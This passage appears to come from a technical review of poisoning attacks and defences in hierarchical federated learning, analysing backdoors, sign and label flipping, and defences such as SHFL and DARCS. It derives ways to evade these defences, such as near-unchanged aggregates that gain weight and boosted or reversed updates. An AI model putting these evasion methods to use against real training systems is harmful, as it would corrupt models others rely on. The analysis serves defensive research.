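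With f below one half, this is the honest model multiplied by a positive number less than 1. Shrinking a network this way may barely change its answers. The Newcastle networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so halving a unit's input halves its output. Leaving aside the constants called biases, shrinking a network with L layers of weights therefore multiplies all its class scores by (1 − 2f) to the power L. Scores of 5, 3 and −1 might become 2.05, 1.23 and −0.41. The first class still has the highest score, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence.

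The MNIST network has four layers of weights, and the CIFAR-10 network has six.

| Flipped edge servers out of 20 | Average model | Class scores, four layers | Class scores, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9w | × 0.66 | × 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.8w | × 0.41 | × 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.5w | × 0.06 | × 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | × 0 | × 0 |

Biases complicate this, because the network adds them instead of multiplying by them. With five flipped servers, a bias in the last layer becomes about 8 times as large relative to the image signal in the four-layer network, and about 32 times as large in the six-layer one. This may partly explain why accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, though CIFAR-10 is also a harder task, on which any disturbance tends to reduce accuracy more. Honest clients also repair some of the damage when they next train.

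The 2024 paper describes the attack as flipping the model's parameters, but a later chapter of the thesis describes it as flipping the aggregated updates. Flipped parameters would shrink the model, while flipped updates would slow training. If a fraction f of the edge servers are flipped and the honest ones all send roughly the update Δ, the global model moves by (1 − 2f)Δ. Two flipped servers out of 20 would cut its speed by a fifth, and five would halve it. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, a model that learns at half speed can still reach a low error after 20 cloud rounds.

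Neither version explains why the error stays within half a percentage point of normal when ten of the 20 edge servers are compromised. Flipped parameters would nearly cancel the honest ones, leaving only the differences between the two groups. Flipped updates would leave the global model close to its random starting point. In both cases, the error should be near 90%.

The "10" may have meant 10% of the 20 edge servers, or two servers. Two flipped servers would fit the small effect well. The thesis's text gives the number of malicious servers as 1, 5 and 10, but its charts label the same values as percentages. But 1% would be a fifth of a server, so the percentage reading doesn't fit all the values either.

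The paper attributes the small effect to the hierarchy's averaging but doesn't test this explanation. The instructions in *HFL-attacks*, the study's code repository, explain how to configure and run the experiments but not why the attack was so weak. Until someone resolves the ambiguity, the result is reasonable evidence that a few sign-flipping edge servers do little harm, but poor evidence that a hierarchy can survive the loss of half of them.

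### Why did backdoors do better in deeper trees?

Targeted label flipping left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, as a backdoor is supposed to do. Its success rate rose with the number of malicious clients. Among the federated systems, the four-level tree was the most vulnerable, followed by the three-level tree and then the single server. (A model trained on all the data in one place was more vulnerable than any of them.)

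The thesis suggests that extra layers help malicious updates spread, and that more frequent aggregation strengthens targeted attacks. The second suggestion seems more convincing, because malicious clients trained on poisoned data in 20 rounds with one server, 40 in the three-level tree and 120 in the four-level tree, which matches the order of vulnerability. Honest clients also trained for longer, but they may have had few examples that would correct the backdoor. If so, extra training would help the system recover from random damage but also help the attacker entrench a backdoor, and the tree's depth might matter little in itself.

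Backdoors also succeeded more often when all the malicious clients were in the area where the coverage of two edge servers overlapped. A client in the overlap can report to both edge servers, so the cloud average may count it twice. If every client has the same amount of data and ten malicious clients out of 100 are counted twice, their combined weight rises from 10% to 20/110, or about 18%. Under plain averaging, the edge servers could remove this advantage by each giving a shared client half its normal weight, provided they can tell that it is the same client.

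### Can the cloud server remove a backdoor afterwards?

Alqattan and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models with Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting a backdoor in a trained model when the defender doesn't know the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that class to almost any image. In a clean model, this pattern is normally fairly large for every class. If the pattern for one class is tiny, it probably resembles the trigger, and the defender can disable the neurons that respond to it.

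The cloud server can run this repair on the global model before sending it to the clients. In the experiments, the repair substantially lowered the backdoor's success rate in all the systems, including both trees.

The cloud server can do this without inspecting any client's update, but the search needs some clean sample images, which the server may not have in federated learning. The search also works better on small added patterns than on natural triggers such as the green cars in the earlier example. It doesn't reveal who planted the backdoor, so malicious clients can start again in the next round.

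### What happens when half the edge servers are malicious?

Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) followed up the first study in *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*. They set out to measure how much the edge servers' models differ during an attack, rather than to update the earlier error rates. In the experiments, which the thesis describes in detail, ten of the 20 edge servers were malicious, either because the attacker controlled them or because their clients were malicious, and the clients' data were extremely non-IID.

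The edge servers were divided into four regions, with five servers in each. In a concentrated attack, all the servers in two regions were malicious. In a spread-out attack, the regions had five, three, two and no malicious servers.

The researchers compared every pair of edge models by angle, distance, correlation and a measure of how their values are distributed, then combined the four results into one discrepancy score. The average score over all pairs was lower under attack than in clean training, because the malicious models resembled one another. A detector that flags only a rise in the average score would therefore miss these attacks.

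Looking at the pattern of differences worked better. An algorithm sorted the edge servers into two groups after the first cloud round. The researchers then used a silhouette score to measure how cleanly the groups separated. The score is close to 1 for compact, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The table gives the range of scores over the three datasets for edge sign flipping.

| System | No attack | Concentrated attack | Spread-out attack |
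|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level tree | 0.36–0.55 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Four-level tree | 0.57–0.60 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.74 |

In the three-level tree, sign flipping made the malicious servers easy to separate from the honest ones. A spread-out attack in the four-level tree was much harder to detect, and some malicious servers ended up in the same group as honest ones. This is probably because a middle server repeatedly averages the models in its region and sends the result back, so honest and malicious edge servers in a mixed region keep restarting from the same contaminated model.

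Even perfect separation wouldn't show which group is malicious. With ten servers in each group, there is no majority to treat as honest, so the cloud server would need other evidence, such as a small trusted dataset on which to test both groups.

### Label flipping in intrusion detection

Label flipping did far more damage in a study of intrusion detection, the task of recognising attacks in network traffic. In *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025) trained a detector through a hierarchy of internet-connected devices, only a few of which deliberately mislabelled traffic. Accuracy fell by 10.53%, from about 95% to about 85%. Recall, the share of each kind of traffic that the detector correctly recognises, also fell.

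The difference from the 0.2-point effect at Newcastle is probably due to how the attackers chose the labels. Random errors partly cancel out, but the intrusion-detection attackers targeted particular classes, and those classes suffered most. If a type of attack makes up a tenth of the test traffic and the detector misses all of it, overall accuracy falls by only ten points, so recall on each class is more informative than overall accuracy for a security system.

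Elmahfoud and colleagues also varied how often the malicious devices were available, since a device that is often offline has fewer chances to poison the model. Their defence identified all the malicious participants and kept accuracy at 95%. This is encouraging, but deliberate mislabelling of a few classes leaves a fairly regular trace in a client's updates, which an attacker who knew about the defence might try to disguise.

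The 10.53% figure measures the damage to a hierarchical system, but it doesn't show how much of that damage the hierarchy caused. A single server with the same clients and data might have lost as much accuracy, or more.

### How strong were these attacks?

Sign flipping is a weak use of a compromised edge server. A flipped update is as long as the honest one, so the two differ by only twice that length. Each edge server in the Newcastle trees had about 5% of the total weight, so flipping one update Δ shifts the global model by about a tenth of Δ. An edge server could instead replace the global model by scaling up its update about 20 times, but Alqattan and colleagues didn't try this.

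Experiments with a single server suggest the omission matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor planted by one boosted update faded only gradually, and even a fairly poor one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The whole Newcastle training run lasted 20 cloud rounds. Some backdoors lasted longer than others. One triggered by striped walls in the background of a photograph worked better than one triggered by green cars, perhaps because honest clients had more images resembling the green cars.

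A cloud server that checked the length of each aggregate would easily detect a large boost, but attackers also have subtler methods. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes three that are common in single-server research. ALIE measures how much honest updates vary in each parameter and shifts the malicious update within that plausible range. Min-Max limits the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update, while Min-Sum limits the sum of its distances from all of them. All three are designed to do as much damage as possible without producing an obvious outlier.

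The thesis acknowledges that its attackers never changed their strategy during training. It also leaves out attackers who coordinate their updates to avoid detection, and attackers who delay or drop updates. A compromised edge server is well placed to do all of these things. Non-IID data would also help an edge server that used ALIE, because the more the honest aggregates vary, the further a malicious one can deviate while still looking normal.

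## How does filtering at the edge and reweighting at the cloud work?

A two-stage defence acts on the clients' updates at the edge, then on the edge aggregates at the cloud. The fullest published example is SHFL (Secure Hierarchical Federated Learning), which Tavallaie and colleagues released in September 2024. Its edge servers drop the clients whose models are farthest from the last global model, and its cloud server gives less weight to edge aggregates that are far from that model. In tests, training with SHFL still worked under an attack that defeated the alternatives. But both stages rely almost entirely on distance from the global model, and an attacker who knows this can evade them.

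### Stage one: dropping distant clients

Each edge server chooses its clients as follows:

1. It receives a model from every client attached to it and measures each model's distance from the last global model. This is ordinary Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences between parameters.
2. It sorts the clients by distance and removes the farthest ones. The number it removes is the operator's estimate of how many attackers each edge server has.
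3. It picks the participants at random from the clients that remain.
4. It averages the participants' models, weighted by amount of data.

For example, if an edge server has ten clients and the operator expects up to three attackers, the server removes the three farthest clients and picks three of the other seven at random. Tavallaie and colleagues use random selection because always taking the closest clients would favour the same kinds of data every round. They blame this bias for Multi-Krum's poor results on non-IID data.

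Each client starts training from the global model, so the distance between its trained model and the global model is the length of its update. Stage one checks this length and ignores the update's direction, so it easily catches a boosted update but is no more likely to remove a sign-flipped update than an honest one.

The number of attackers is hard to estimate correctly. If ten of the 100 clients in the earlier ten-server example are attackers, placed at random, on average 4.1 edge servers have one attacker and 2.6 have two or more. An estimate of one per edge server is too low for those 2.6. An estimate of three is high enough for about 99% of edge servers, but it removes 30 clients, at least 20 of them honest. An attacker that remains among the other seven clients has a 3 in 7 chance of taking part, compared with 3 in 10 if the edge server had picked at random from all its clients. If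 picked, it controls a third of the edge aggregate, assuming equal amounts of data.

The timing of client selection may leave another gap. In the published description, the edge server ranks the clients and then asks the chosen ones to train. The settings list a selection interval of three rounds, which suggests that a chosen client stays selected for that long. If the edge server doesn't check the models that arrive between rankings, a client could send a clean model for the ranking and poisoned ones afterwards.

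Stage one also requires the edge server to read every client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Stage two: scoring the edge aggregates

Some attackers will get through, so the cloud server scores each edge aggregate before averaging. Let Nₑ be the number of training examples behind the aggregate of edge server e, and dₑ its distance from the last global model. The score is

xₑ = (Nₑ / smallest N) × (largest d / dₑ)

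Twice the data doubles the score, and twice the distance halves it.

The cloud server then divides a fixed total weight τ among the aggregates, giving each one at least a minimum ζ. Writing aₑ for the weight of edge server e, it chooses the weights that maximise

Σ xₑ log(aₑ + 1)

subject to aₑ ≥ ζ for every edge server and Σ aₑ ≤ τ. The new global model is the average of the edge aggregates with shares aₑ / τ.

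The logarithm spreads the weight across the aggregates because each extra unit of weight given to one aggregate adds less to the sum than the one before. If the sum were Σ xₑaₑ, the best solution would give all the spare weight to the aggregate with the highest score.

### Deriving the weights

Tavallaie and colleagues solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers, but the idea is simple. A little extra weight on aggregate e raises the sum at the rate xₑ / (aₑ + 1). At the best solution, this rate must be the same for every aggregate above the minimum, since otherwise the cloud server could improve the sum by moving weight from one to another. Call the common rate v. Then

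aₑ = xₑ / v − 1

Now suppose F aggregates are at the minimum and K are above it, and let S be the sum of the scores of those K. The K weights must add up to whatever the minimum weights leave over:

S / v − K = τ − Fζ

Solving for 1/v and substituting it gives the weight of each aggregate above the minimum:

aₑ = xₑ (τ − Fζ + K) / S − 1

The −1 comes from the "+1" inside the logarithm, and it makes the rule much harsher. If the rule used log(aₑ) and had no minimum, weights would be proportional to scores. Among ten aggregates with equal data, one twice as far away as the others would then get 5.3% of the weight, compared with 1% under SHFL.

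The cloud server must still decide which aggregates get the minimum weight, ζ. SHFL applies the formula once with every aggregate included and sets any weight at or below ζ to ζ. It then applies the formula again to the rest. Checking once isn't always enough, because raising some aggregates to the minimum leaves less weight for the others. Suppose τ = 10, ζ = 0.1 and all ten edge servers have equal data. Five aggregates are at distance 1, one is at 3⅓ and four are at 100. The middle one gets 0.12 in the first pass, just above the minimum. After the cloud server raises the four distant aggregates to 0.1, the formula gives the middle one −0.12, so its model would be subtracted from the average. Repeating the check until no weight falls below the minimum fixes this. Here, the middle aggregate also gets 0.1 and the five close ones get 1.9 each.

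### A worked example

Suppose ten edge servers have equal data, and their weights add up to 10, with a minimum of 0.1 each. If all the aggregates are equally far from the global model, each gets a weight of 1, or 10% of the total.

Now suppose one aggregate is ten times as far away as the others. It scores 1 and the other nine score 10 each, so the scores add up to 91. The first pass gives the distant aggregate

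1 × (10 + 10) / 91 − 1 = −0.78

This is below the minimum, so its weight becomes 0.1. Each of the other nine gets

10 × (10 − 0.1 + 9) / 90 − 1 = 1.1

The distant aggregate's share has fallen from 10% to 1%, and each of the others has risen to 11%.

In this set-up, an aggregate reaches the minimum once it is about 1.9 times as far away as the rest, well short of ten times. The table shows its share at several distances and its pull on the global model, which is the share multiplied by the distance.

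| Distance compared with the other nine | Share of the weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 3.8% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 |

SHFL works best against an aggregate about twice as far away as the others. It cuts that aggregate's pull to a tenth of what it would be with equal weights. At greater distances, the aggregate's share stays at 1%, but its pull keeps growing.

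### What if an aggregate is extremely far away?

The table points to one weakness, and the opposite case, a very close aggregate, points to another. Both follow from the formula, but neither is a published attack, and the SHFL experiments didn't test either one.

An attacker can cancel a 1% share by boosting the deviation 100 times. Under equal weights, a compromised edge server would need to boost it only 10 times to replace the global model, so SHFL makes the attacker send a larger number but doesn't limit the damage. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine input can move a weighted average anywhere when the weights are fixed. SHFL's weights depend on the inputs, but the proof still applies because once the attacker's aggregate is at the minimum, moving it farther away multiplies all the honest scores by the same factor and leaves every weight unchanged.

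A compromised edge server can send such an aggregate directly. A malicious client would first have to get past stage one, which removes the longest updates, so attacks by clients would mainly be a problem when an edge server has more malicious clients than the operator estimated.

Setting the minimum to zero would close the gap, because the cloud server would then ignore any single aggregate more than about 2.1 times as far away as the other nine. But an honest edge server's aggregate can also be that far away if its clients have unusual data, and the cloud server would ignore it too. Clipping the norms of the edge servers' updates seems a better fix, because it would limit a distant aggregate's influence without excluding it.

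### What if it is extremely close?

Suppose instead that one aggregate is ten times closer to the global model than the others. It scores 10 and the rest score 1 each. The first pass gives each of the nine 20/19 − 1 = 0.05, so they all go to the minimum of 0.1. The close aggregate gets everything else:

10 × (10 − 0.9 + 1) / 10 − 1 = 9.1

That is 91% of the weight, the most any one aggregate can get with these settings. An aggregate twice as close as the others gets 26%, and one five times as close gets 61%.

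An aggregate close to the last global model has learned little since then. If the nine honest aggregates all contain the same update Δ, the global model should move by about 0.9Δ even when the tenth contributes nothing. With SHFL's weights, the honest aggregates move it by only 0.09Δ. An attacker can cancel nearly all of that movement by giving the tenth aggregate an update of −0.1Δ, which contributes −0.091Δ after weighting.

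A participant can cause this without intending harm. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) studied clients that want the finished model but contribute no training. The simplest free-rider sends back the global model unchanged. They proved that under ordinary federated averaging, training still converges on average to the model that the honest clients would have produced. Federated averaging weights a free-rider only by how much data it says it has.

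SHFL instead gives more weight to an edge server that has a free-rider. Stage one never removes the free-rider, because its update has zero length. If one of an edge server's three participants is a free-rider and the honest updates all agree, the edge aggregate moves only two thirds as far as the others, and its share of the weight rises from 10% to about 19%. An edge server that returned the global model unchanged would have a distance of zero and an undefined score, but Tavallaie and colleagues assume that this never happens. A server can easily spot an unchanged model, so Fraboni and colleagues also consider free-riders that add a little random noise. Under SHFL, an edge server that did this would have a tiny distance and a huge score.

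The score is similarly vulnerable to inflated data counts. An edge server that reports ten times its real amount of data gets 91% of the weight under SHFL, compared with 53% under plain averaging.

Both stages also depend on the last global model being sound. If an attack succeeds once, the corrupted model becomes the reference for the next round. Honest aggregates that would repair the damage are then far from the reference, so they get less weight than aggregates that leave the damage in place.

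### The gradient-ascent attack

Tavallaie and colleagues tested SHFL against random label flipping and a stronger attack called projected gradient ascent. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, designed the second attack for federated learning with one server. A malicious client carries it out in three steps:

1. It starts from the global model and trains on normal data, but reverses every gradient step so that the model's error rises instead of falling.
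2. It scales the resulting update so that it is no longer than the average honest update, which it estimates from the updates of the clients under its control.
3. It tries a range of scaling factors and picks the one that moves the server's result farthest from the honest average, given the aggregation rule the server uses.

The attacker needs to know the aggregation rule to choose how to scale its update. It can multiply the update by a very large number if the rule is plain averaging, but it scales the update to exactly the permitted length if the rule is norm clipping.

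Tavallaie and colleagues changed the second step. They assumed that an attacker can't see other clients' updates, because their clients are small devices that can reach only a local edge server. Their attacker instead scales the poisoned update by the length of the global model. They don't mention adapting the attack to SHFL's own rule.

This change matters a lot for a defence based on length. An update as long as the average honest one would rank somewhere in the middle, so stage one would usually keep it. The modified attack doesn't match the length of its update to the honest ones, so the update may stand out much more. The original attack doesn't strictly need the other clients' updates either, because a malicious client could train once on its own clean data and measure the length of the result.

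*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) lists the use of simple attacks as a common pitfall in testing, because a defence can look robust until it faces an attack designed for it. For SHFL, the obvious tailored attacks are an update of average length that points the wrong way and an edge aggregate that barely moves.

### What did the experiments find?

The tests simulated 100 clients split evenly among ten edge servers. Thirty clients took part in each of the 100 training rounds. In the IID tests, every client had a random sample of the data. In the non-IID tests, every client had examples of only one class, such as a single digit.

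Five or ten of the 100 clients attacked using gradient ascent. Tavallaie and colleagues chose these numbers because, in a simple test, plain averaging worked with one or three such attackers but became unstable with five. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached during training, with ten attackers and non-IID data.

| Method | MNIST, convolutional network | MNIST, simple network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
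|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| SHFL | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain averaging | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

An accuracy of 0.10 is no better than guessing. SHFL was far more accurate than the other methods on every dataset, although on MNIST with the convolutional network its accuracy was 16 points lower than without an attack.

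The figures are noisy. SHFL did seven or eight points better with ten attackers than with five in three of the four non-IID tests. Extra attackers shouldn't help, so differences of this size may be chance. The gaps between SHFL and the other methods are much bigger.

Maximum accuracy is also a strange way to measure an attack, because a model can reach a high accuracy and then collapse. In one IID test on MNIST, Multi-Krum fell from 97.61% to 14.14% at round 26 and never recovered, yet its maximum is 0.97, almost the same as SHFL's 0.98. SHFL stayed above 80% throughout the IID tests with that network, so most of its advantage doesn't show up in the maximum. Neither do SHFL's own temporary drops in the non-IID tests. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends reporting an attack's effect, the stability of that effect, and the loss of ordinary accuracy together,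 since a peak or final figure can mislead. SHFL's choice at least follows Shejwalkar and colleagues, who used maximum accuracy in the paper that introduced the attack.

Label flipping was weaker, so the researchers used 30 or 40 malicious clients. These are the maximum accuracies with 40:

| Method | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
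| SHFL | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Plain averaging | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

SHFL again did best on non-IID data. On IID CIFAR-10, however, plain averaging did slightly better than SHFL, and the gap was wider with 30 attackers (0.49 to 0.41). Tavallaie and colleagues think the attack did so little harm there that removing clients did more harm than good, because it discarded honest data.

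SHFL's label-flipping results on IID Fashion-MNIST look wrong for 30 and 40 attackers. The maximum is 0.97 in both cases, but plain averaging with the same network reached only 0.88 with no attack. SHFL's result on MNIST is also 0.97, so the Fashion-MNIST figure may be a copying error.

Without attackers, SHFL lost little accuracy by the end of training but sometimes learned more slowly at first. With the convolutional network and the higher of two learning rates, it reached 73.5% accuracy on MNIST after 20 rounds, while plain averaging reached 85.4%. By round 80, both were at about 95%.

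### Did the reweighting work?

Tavallaie and colleagues published the weights the cloud assigned to edge servers in three consecutive rounds, during which edge servers 3 and 4 each had an attacker among their participants. If the cloud weighted all the servers equally, each weight would be 1.

| Edge server | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (poisoned) | 1.70 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 4 (poisoned) | 1.72 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
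| The other eight | 0.81–0.85 | 0.81–1.02 | 1.10–1.53 |

They present this as evidence that SHFL can recover after an attacker gets through stage one, and in round 2 it cuts both poisoned aggregates to the minimum weight. In rounds 0 and 1, however, the poisoned aggregates had the highest weights, together receiving 34% and 29% of the total, when equal weights would have given them 20%.

This can happen because the formula gives more weight to aggregates that are closer to the global model. All the edge servers used equal amounts of data, so the weights in round 0 imply that the poisoned aggregates were only about two thirds as far from the global model as the honest ones. If one of three participants at each of the two edge servers had sent back the global model almost unchanged, the formula would give those servers 1.73 each and the others 0.82, very close to the actual weights. The trace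 doesn't include the clients' updates, so there could be another cause. Whatever the cause, rewarding closeness gave poisoned aggregates extra weight in SHFL's own experiments. By round 2, they must have been at least about twice as far away as a typical honest aggregate, and the rule worked as intended.

### How fair was the comparison?

Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and plain averaging ran with 100 clients connected directly to the cloud server, while SHFL used ten edge servers. Tavallaie and colleagues did this because the other rules are designed for a single stage of aggregation. But the tests can't separate the effect of SHFL's defence from the effect of the hierarchy. A hierarchy with plain averaging at both stages would have been a useful baseline. So would SHFL with only one of its two stages switched on, because most of the benefit could come from the filter at the edge.

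The trimmed mean's fall to random guessing on IID MNIST within 30 rounds is also surprising. If the server cuts at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, every parameter of the result stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the poisoned ones are. The collapse therefore suggests that the server cut too few values or used the rule in an unusual way. The paper says that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean "perform client selection" before plain averaging, but the standard trimmed mean doesn't select clients.

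The comparison omits norm clipping, although the SHFL paper describes it. This is unfortunate because clipping also acts on the length of updates and needs no estimate of the number of attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that it protected large single-server systems about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean when up to 1% of clients were malicious. With each of the three defenses, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings.

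Shejwalkar and colleagues would also object to the share of attackers in SHFL's tests. They argue that in a system with thousands to billions of phones, an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or fully control 0.01%. SHFL's tests used 5% to 10% for the gradient-ascent attack, which requires full control, and 30% to 40% for label flipping. This objection is weaker for small networks, because 10% of SHFL's network is only ten devices, while 10% of a billion phones is 100 million.

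A more important limit is that only clients attack in these experiments, and nobody sends a made-up aggregate or a false data count. The results are good evidence that SHFL helps against crude attacks by clients with non-IID data, but they provide no evidence about compromised edge servers, where the formula gives reasons to expect problems.

### An energy-aware version

*Energy-Aware Secure Hierarchical Federated Learning for 5G/6G Edge Networks* (Ali, 2026) extended SHFL to save battery power. The new system, EA-SHFL, gives priority to clients with more charge, more computing power and a better record of reliability. Clients also train with low-precision numbers, which makes their uploads smaller.

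EA-SHFL adds two checks at the edge. The first compares each update's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the update does, with the hash the client recorded in a shared ledger. This detects changes made after the client recorded the hash, but not poison that was there from the start. The second measures how far an update lies from the previous round's average. If the distance is suspicious, the edge server compares the update's direction with the same device's earlier contributions. Using direction improves on SHFL, though only updates that already look too distant get this check.

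The cloud server chooses shares θₑ that minimise Σ θₑdₑ², where dₑ is again the distance from a reference model. The shares add up to 1, and each edge server gets a minimum share that depends on its trust score. Unlike SHFL's objective, this one has no logarithm, so if the reference model is fixed, the sum is smallest when every aggregate gets its minimum and the closest one gets all the rest. With ten edge servers and a minimum of 5% each, the closest gets 55%, even if it is only slightly closer than the others. An attacker therefore has even more reason to send an aggregate that is very close to the reference model.

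The published trust formula for clients also appears to contain a mistake. It raises a client's trust in proportion to its distance from the edge average, so the most extreme client gains the most trust. The intended term was probably one minus the distance ratio.

Ali simulated up to 200 devices and ten edge servers, with 20% of the clients malicious. The energy results compare EA-SHFL directly with SHFL:

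| Method | Total energy | Energy for transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2,010 kJ | 980 kJ |
| Plain averaging | 1,850 kJ | 920 kJ |
| SHFL | 1,650 kJ | 750 kJ |
| EA-SHFL | 1,165 kJ | 435 kJ |

Under attack, EA-SHFL reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.1% for Multi-Krum and 74.5% for plain averaging, so it seems to offer some protection. The security results don't include SHFL, the system it extends, so it isn't clear whether EA-SHFL is any safer than SHFL. Ali credits the initial edge checks, including the hash comparison, with catching 89% of the poisoned updates. If the hash comparison caught many of them, many of the simulated attackers must have changed their updates after recording the hashes, which a careful attacker wouldn't do.

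Unlike the SHFL paper, this one reports a test without the edge checks, in which 3.2 times as many malicious updates reached the aggregation step. Ali also points out a new risk in relying on what devices report about their batteries, since a malicious client could claim to be fully charged and take part more often.

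## What other two-stage defences have been built?

SHFL measures how far a model has moved from the last global model. Other defences for hierarchical systems also use the direction of a client's update, the client's past record, or how closely its data resemble other clients' data. Some drop suspect updates, some give them less weight, and one sends them to the cloud at lower precision.

### Early systems

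At least two teams had published defences against model poisoning in networks with two levels of aggregation before Tavallaie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that its impact on these networks was still an "unresolved research problem".

Yujie Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection in Cloud-Edge-End Cooperation Networks*, called their system R-HFL. It has only one defensive stage, at the edge, and the cloud server takes a plain average of whatever the edge servers send. Each edge server compares every client's model with the edge model from the previous round, using cosine similarity:

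similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The edge server averages only the clients whose similarity is above a threshold t.

The tests used five edge servers with five clients each, and each client had MNIST images of only two digits. In every edge round, each client had a 50% chance of sending a poisoned model. Without attacks, the hierarchy reached 88.71% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in percent.

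| Attack | No defence | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the model | 40.55 | 41.08 | 86.42 | 86.28 |
| Sign of every parameter flipped | 1.16 | 86.41 | 86.41 | 86.16 |
| Random noise added to the training data | 84.69 | 84.69 | 84.70 | 86.43 |

Flipping the whole model gives a similarity close to −1, so any of these thresholds detects it. Heavy random noise is harder to detect because, in a model with many parameters, the noise lies almost at right angles to the original. The similarity is about equally likely to fall just above or just below zero, so a threshold of 0 misses about half of the poisoned models. If half the models are poisoned, the filter should judge about 75% correctly; the measured figure was 71%.

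R-HFL has one advantage over a median. It can cope when at least three of an edge server's five clients attack, because it compares clients with an earlier model instead of with one another. With these odds, that happens in half of all rounds, and it would defeat a median.

However, the filter compares whole models, and one round of training may change a model only slightly. At t = 0.5, a client can add an update of up to 87% of the edge model's length in any direction and still pass. Even at t = 0.95, the limit is 31%. An attacker who flips the sign of the update, instead of the whole model, would therefore probably pass. Cosine similarity also ignores length. If one of five clients multiplied a mildly poisoned model by 100, the angle would stay the same, but that client's parameters would make up about 96% of the sum.

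Yujie Zhou and colleagues also proved that if the filter drops client i with probability pᵢ, training converges towards a model that gives that client a weight of 1 − pᵢ. An honest client that the filter drops 80% of the time therefore counts only a fifth as much as one it never drops.

*Toward Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning in Internet of Vehicles* (Hongliang Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents RoHFL, a system that uses a logarithm to normalise updates that malicious vehicles have scaled up. Logarithms grow slowly, so multiplying a number by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its natural logarithm. RoHFL also takes each vehicle's reputation into account when it combines updates. In tests on several popular datasets, it resisted poisoning better than earlier methods.

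### Several checks at both levels

*Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) presents DARCS, a system that combines length, direction and reputation. Nearby vehicles form clusters, and one vehicle in each cluster acts as the edge server. The mobile operator's core network acts as the cloud server.

In each round, the edge server does the following:

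1. It leaves out vehicles that it has recently blocked, and picks the most reliable 75% of the rest.
2. It measures the length of each update and computes a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between that length and the mean. If the Z-score is 3 or more in either direction, it blocks the vehicle for five rounds.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining update and the cluster's mean update. If a vehicle's similarity has changed by more than a threshold since the previous round, the edge server goes back to the parameters it stored for that vehicle in the previous round.
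4. It averages the accepted updates, weighted by each vehicle's reliability score.

The reliability score is the vehicle's average accuracy so far, plus the share of rounds in which it contributed, minus the share in which the edge server flagged it. The three parts count equally in the tests. Measuring accuracy requires a validation dataset, so each edge server needs some trusted data of its own.

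The threshold in step 3 starts at 0.9. For a vehicle whose average accuracy is above 95%, the edge server lowers the threshold in steps of 0.05, to a minimum of 0.2. This makes the check strictest for the vehicles with the best records, which HaghighiFard and Coleri worry may become careless.

### A scoring step in numbers

Suppose the model is a single number and the edge server has picked 12 vehicles. Ten honest vehicles send an update of 2. One attacker sends 10, and another sends −2, the reverse of the honest update.

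Eleven of the updates have length 2 and one has length 10, so the mean length is 2.67 and the standard deviation is 2.21. The long update has a Z-score of

(10 − 2.67) / 2.21 = 3.3

The edge server blocks its sender. The other 11 updates all have a Z-score of −0.3 and pass, including the reversed one, which has a normal length.

The mean of the remaining updates is (10 × 2 − 2) / 11 = 1.64. The honest updates have a similarity of 1 with this mean, and the reversed update has a similarity of −1. If the second attacker behaved honestly in the previous round, its similarity has dropped from 1 to −1. This change of 2 is well over the threshold, so the edge server uses the older parameters. But if the attacker also sent a reversed update in the previous round, its similarity hasn't changed, and the edge server accepts the update.

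The reliability score then provides some protection. Suppose each honest vehicle has an average accuracy of 0.95, has contributed in every round and has never been flagged, which gives it a score of 1.95. The attacker has an average accuracy of 0.80, has contributed in 60% of rounds and has been flagged in 30%:

0.80 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 1.10

Its share of the average falls from 9.1% to 5.3%, which raises the cluster's combined update from 1.64 to 1.79. Without the attack, the combined update would be 2.

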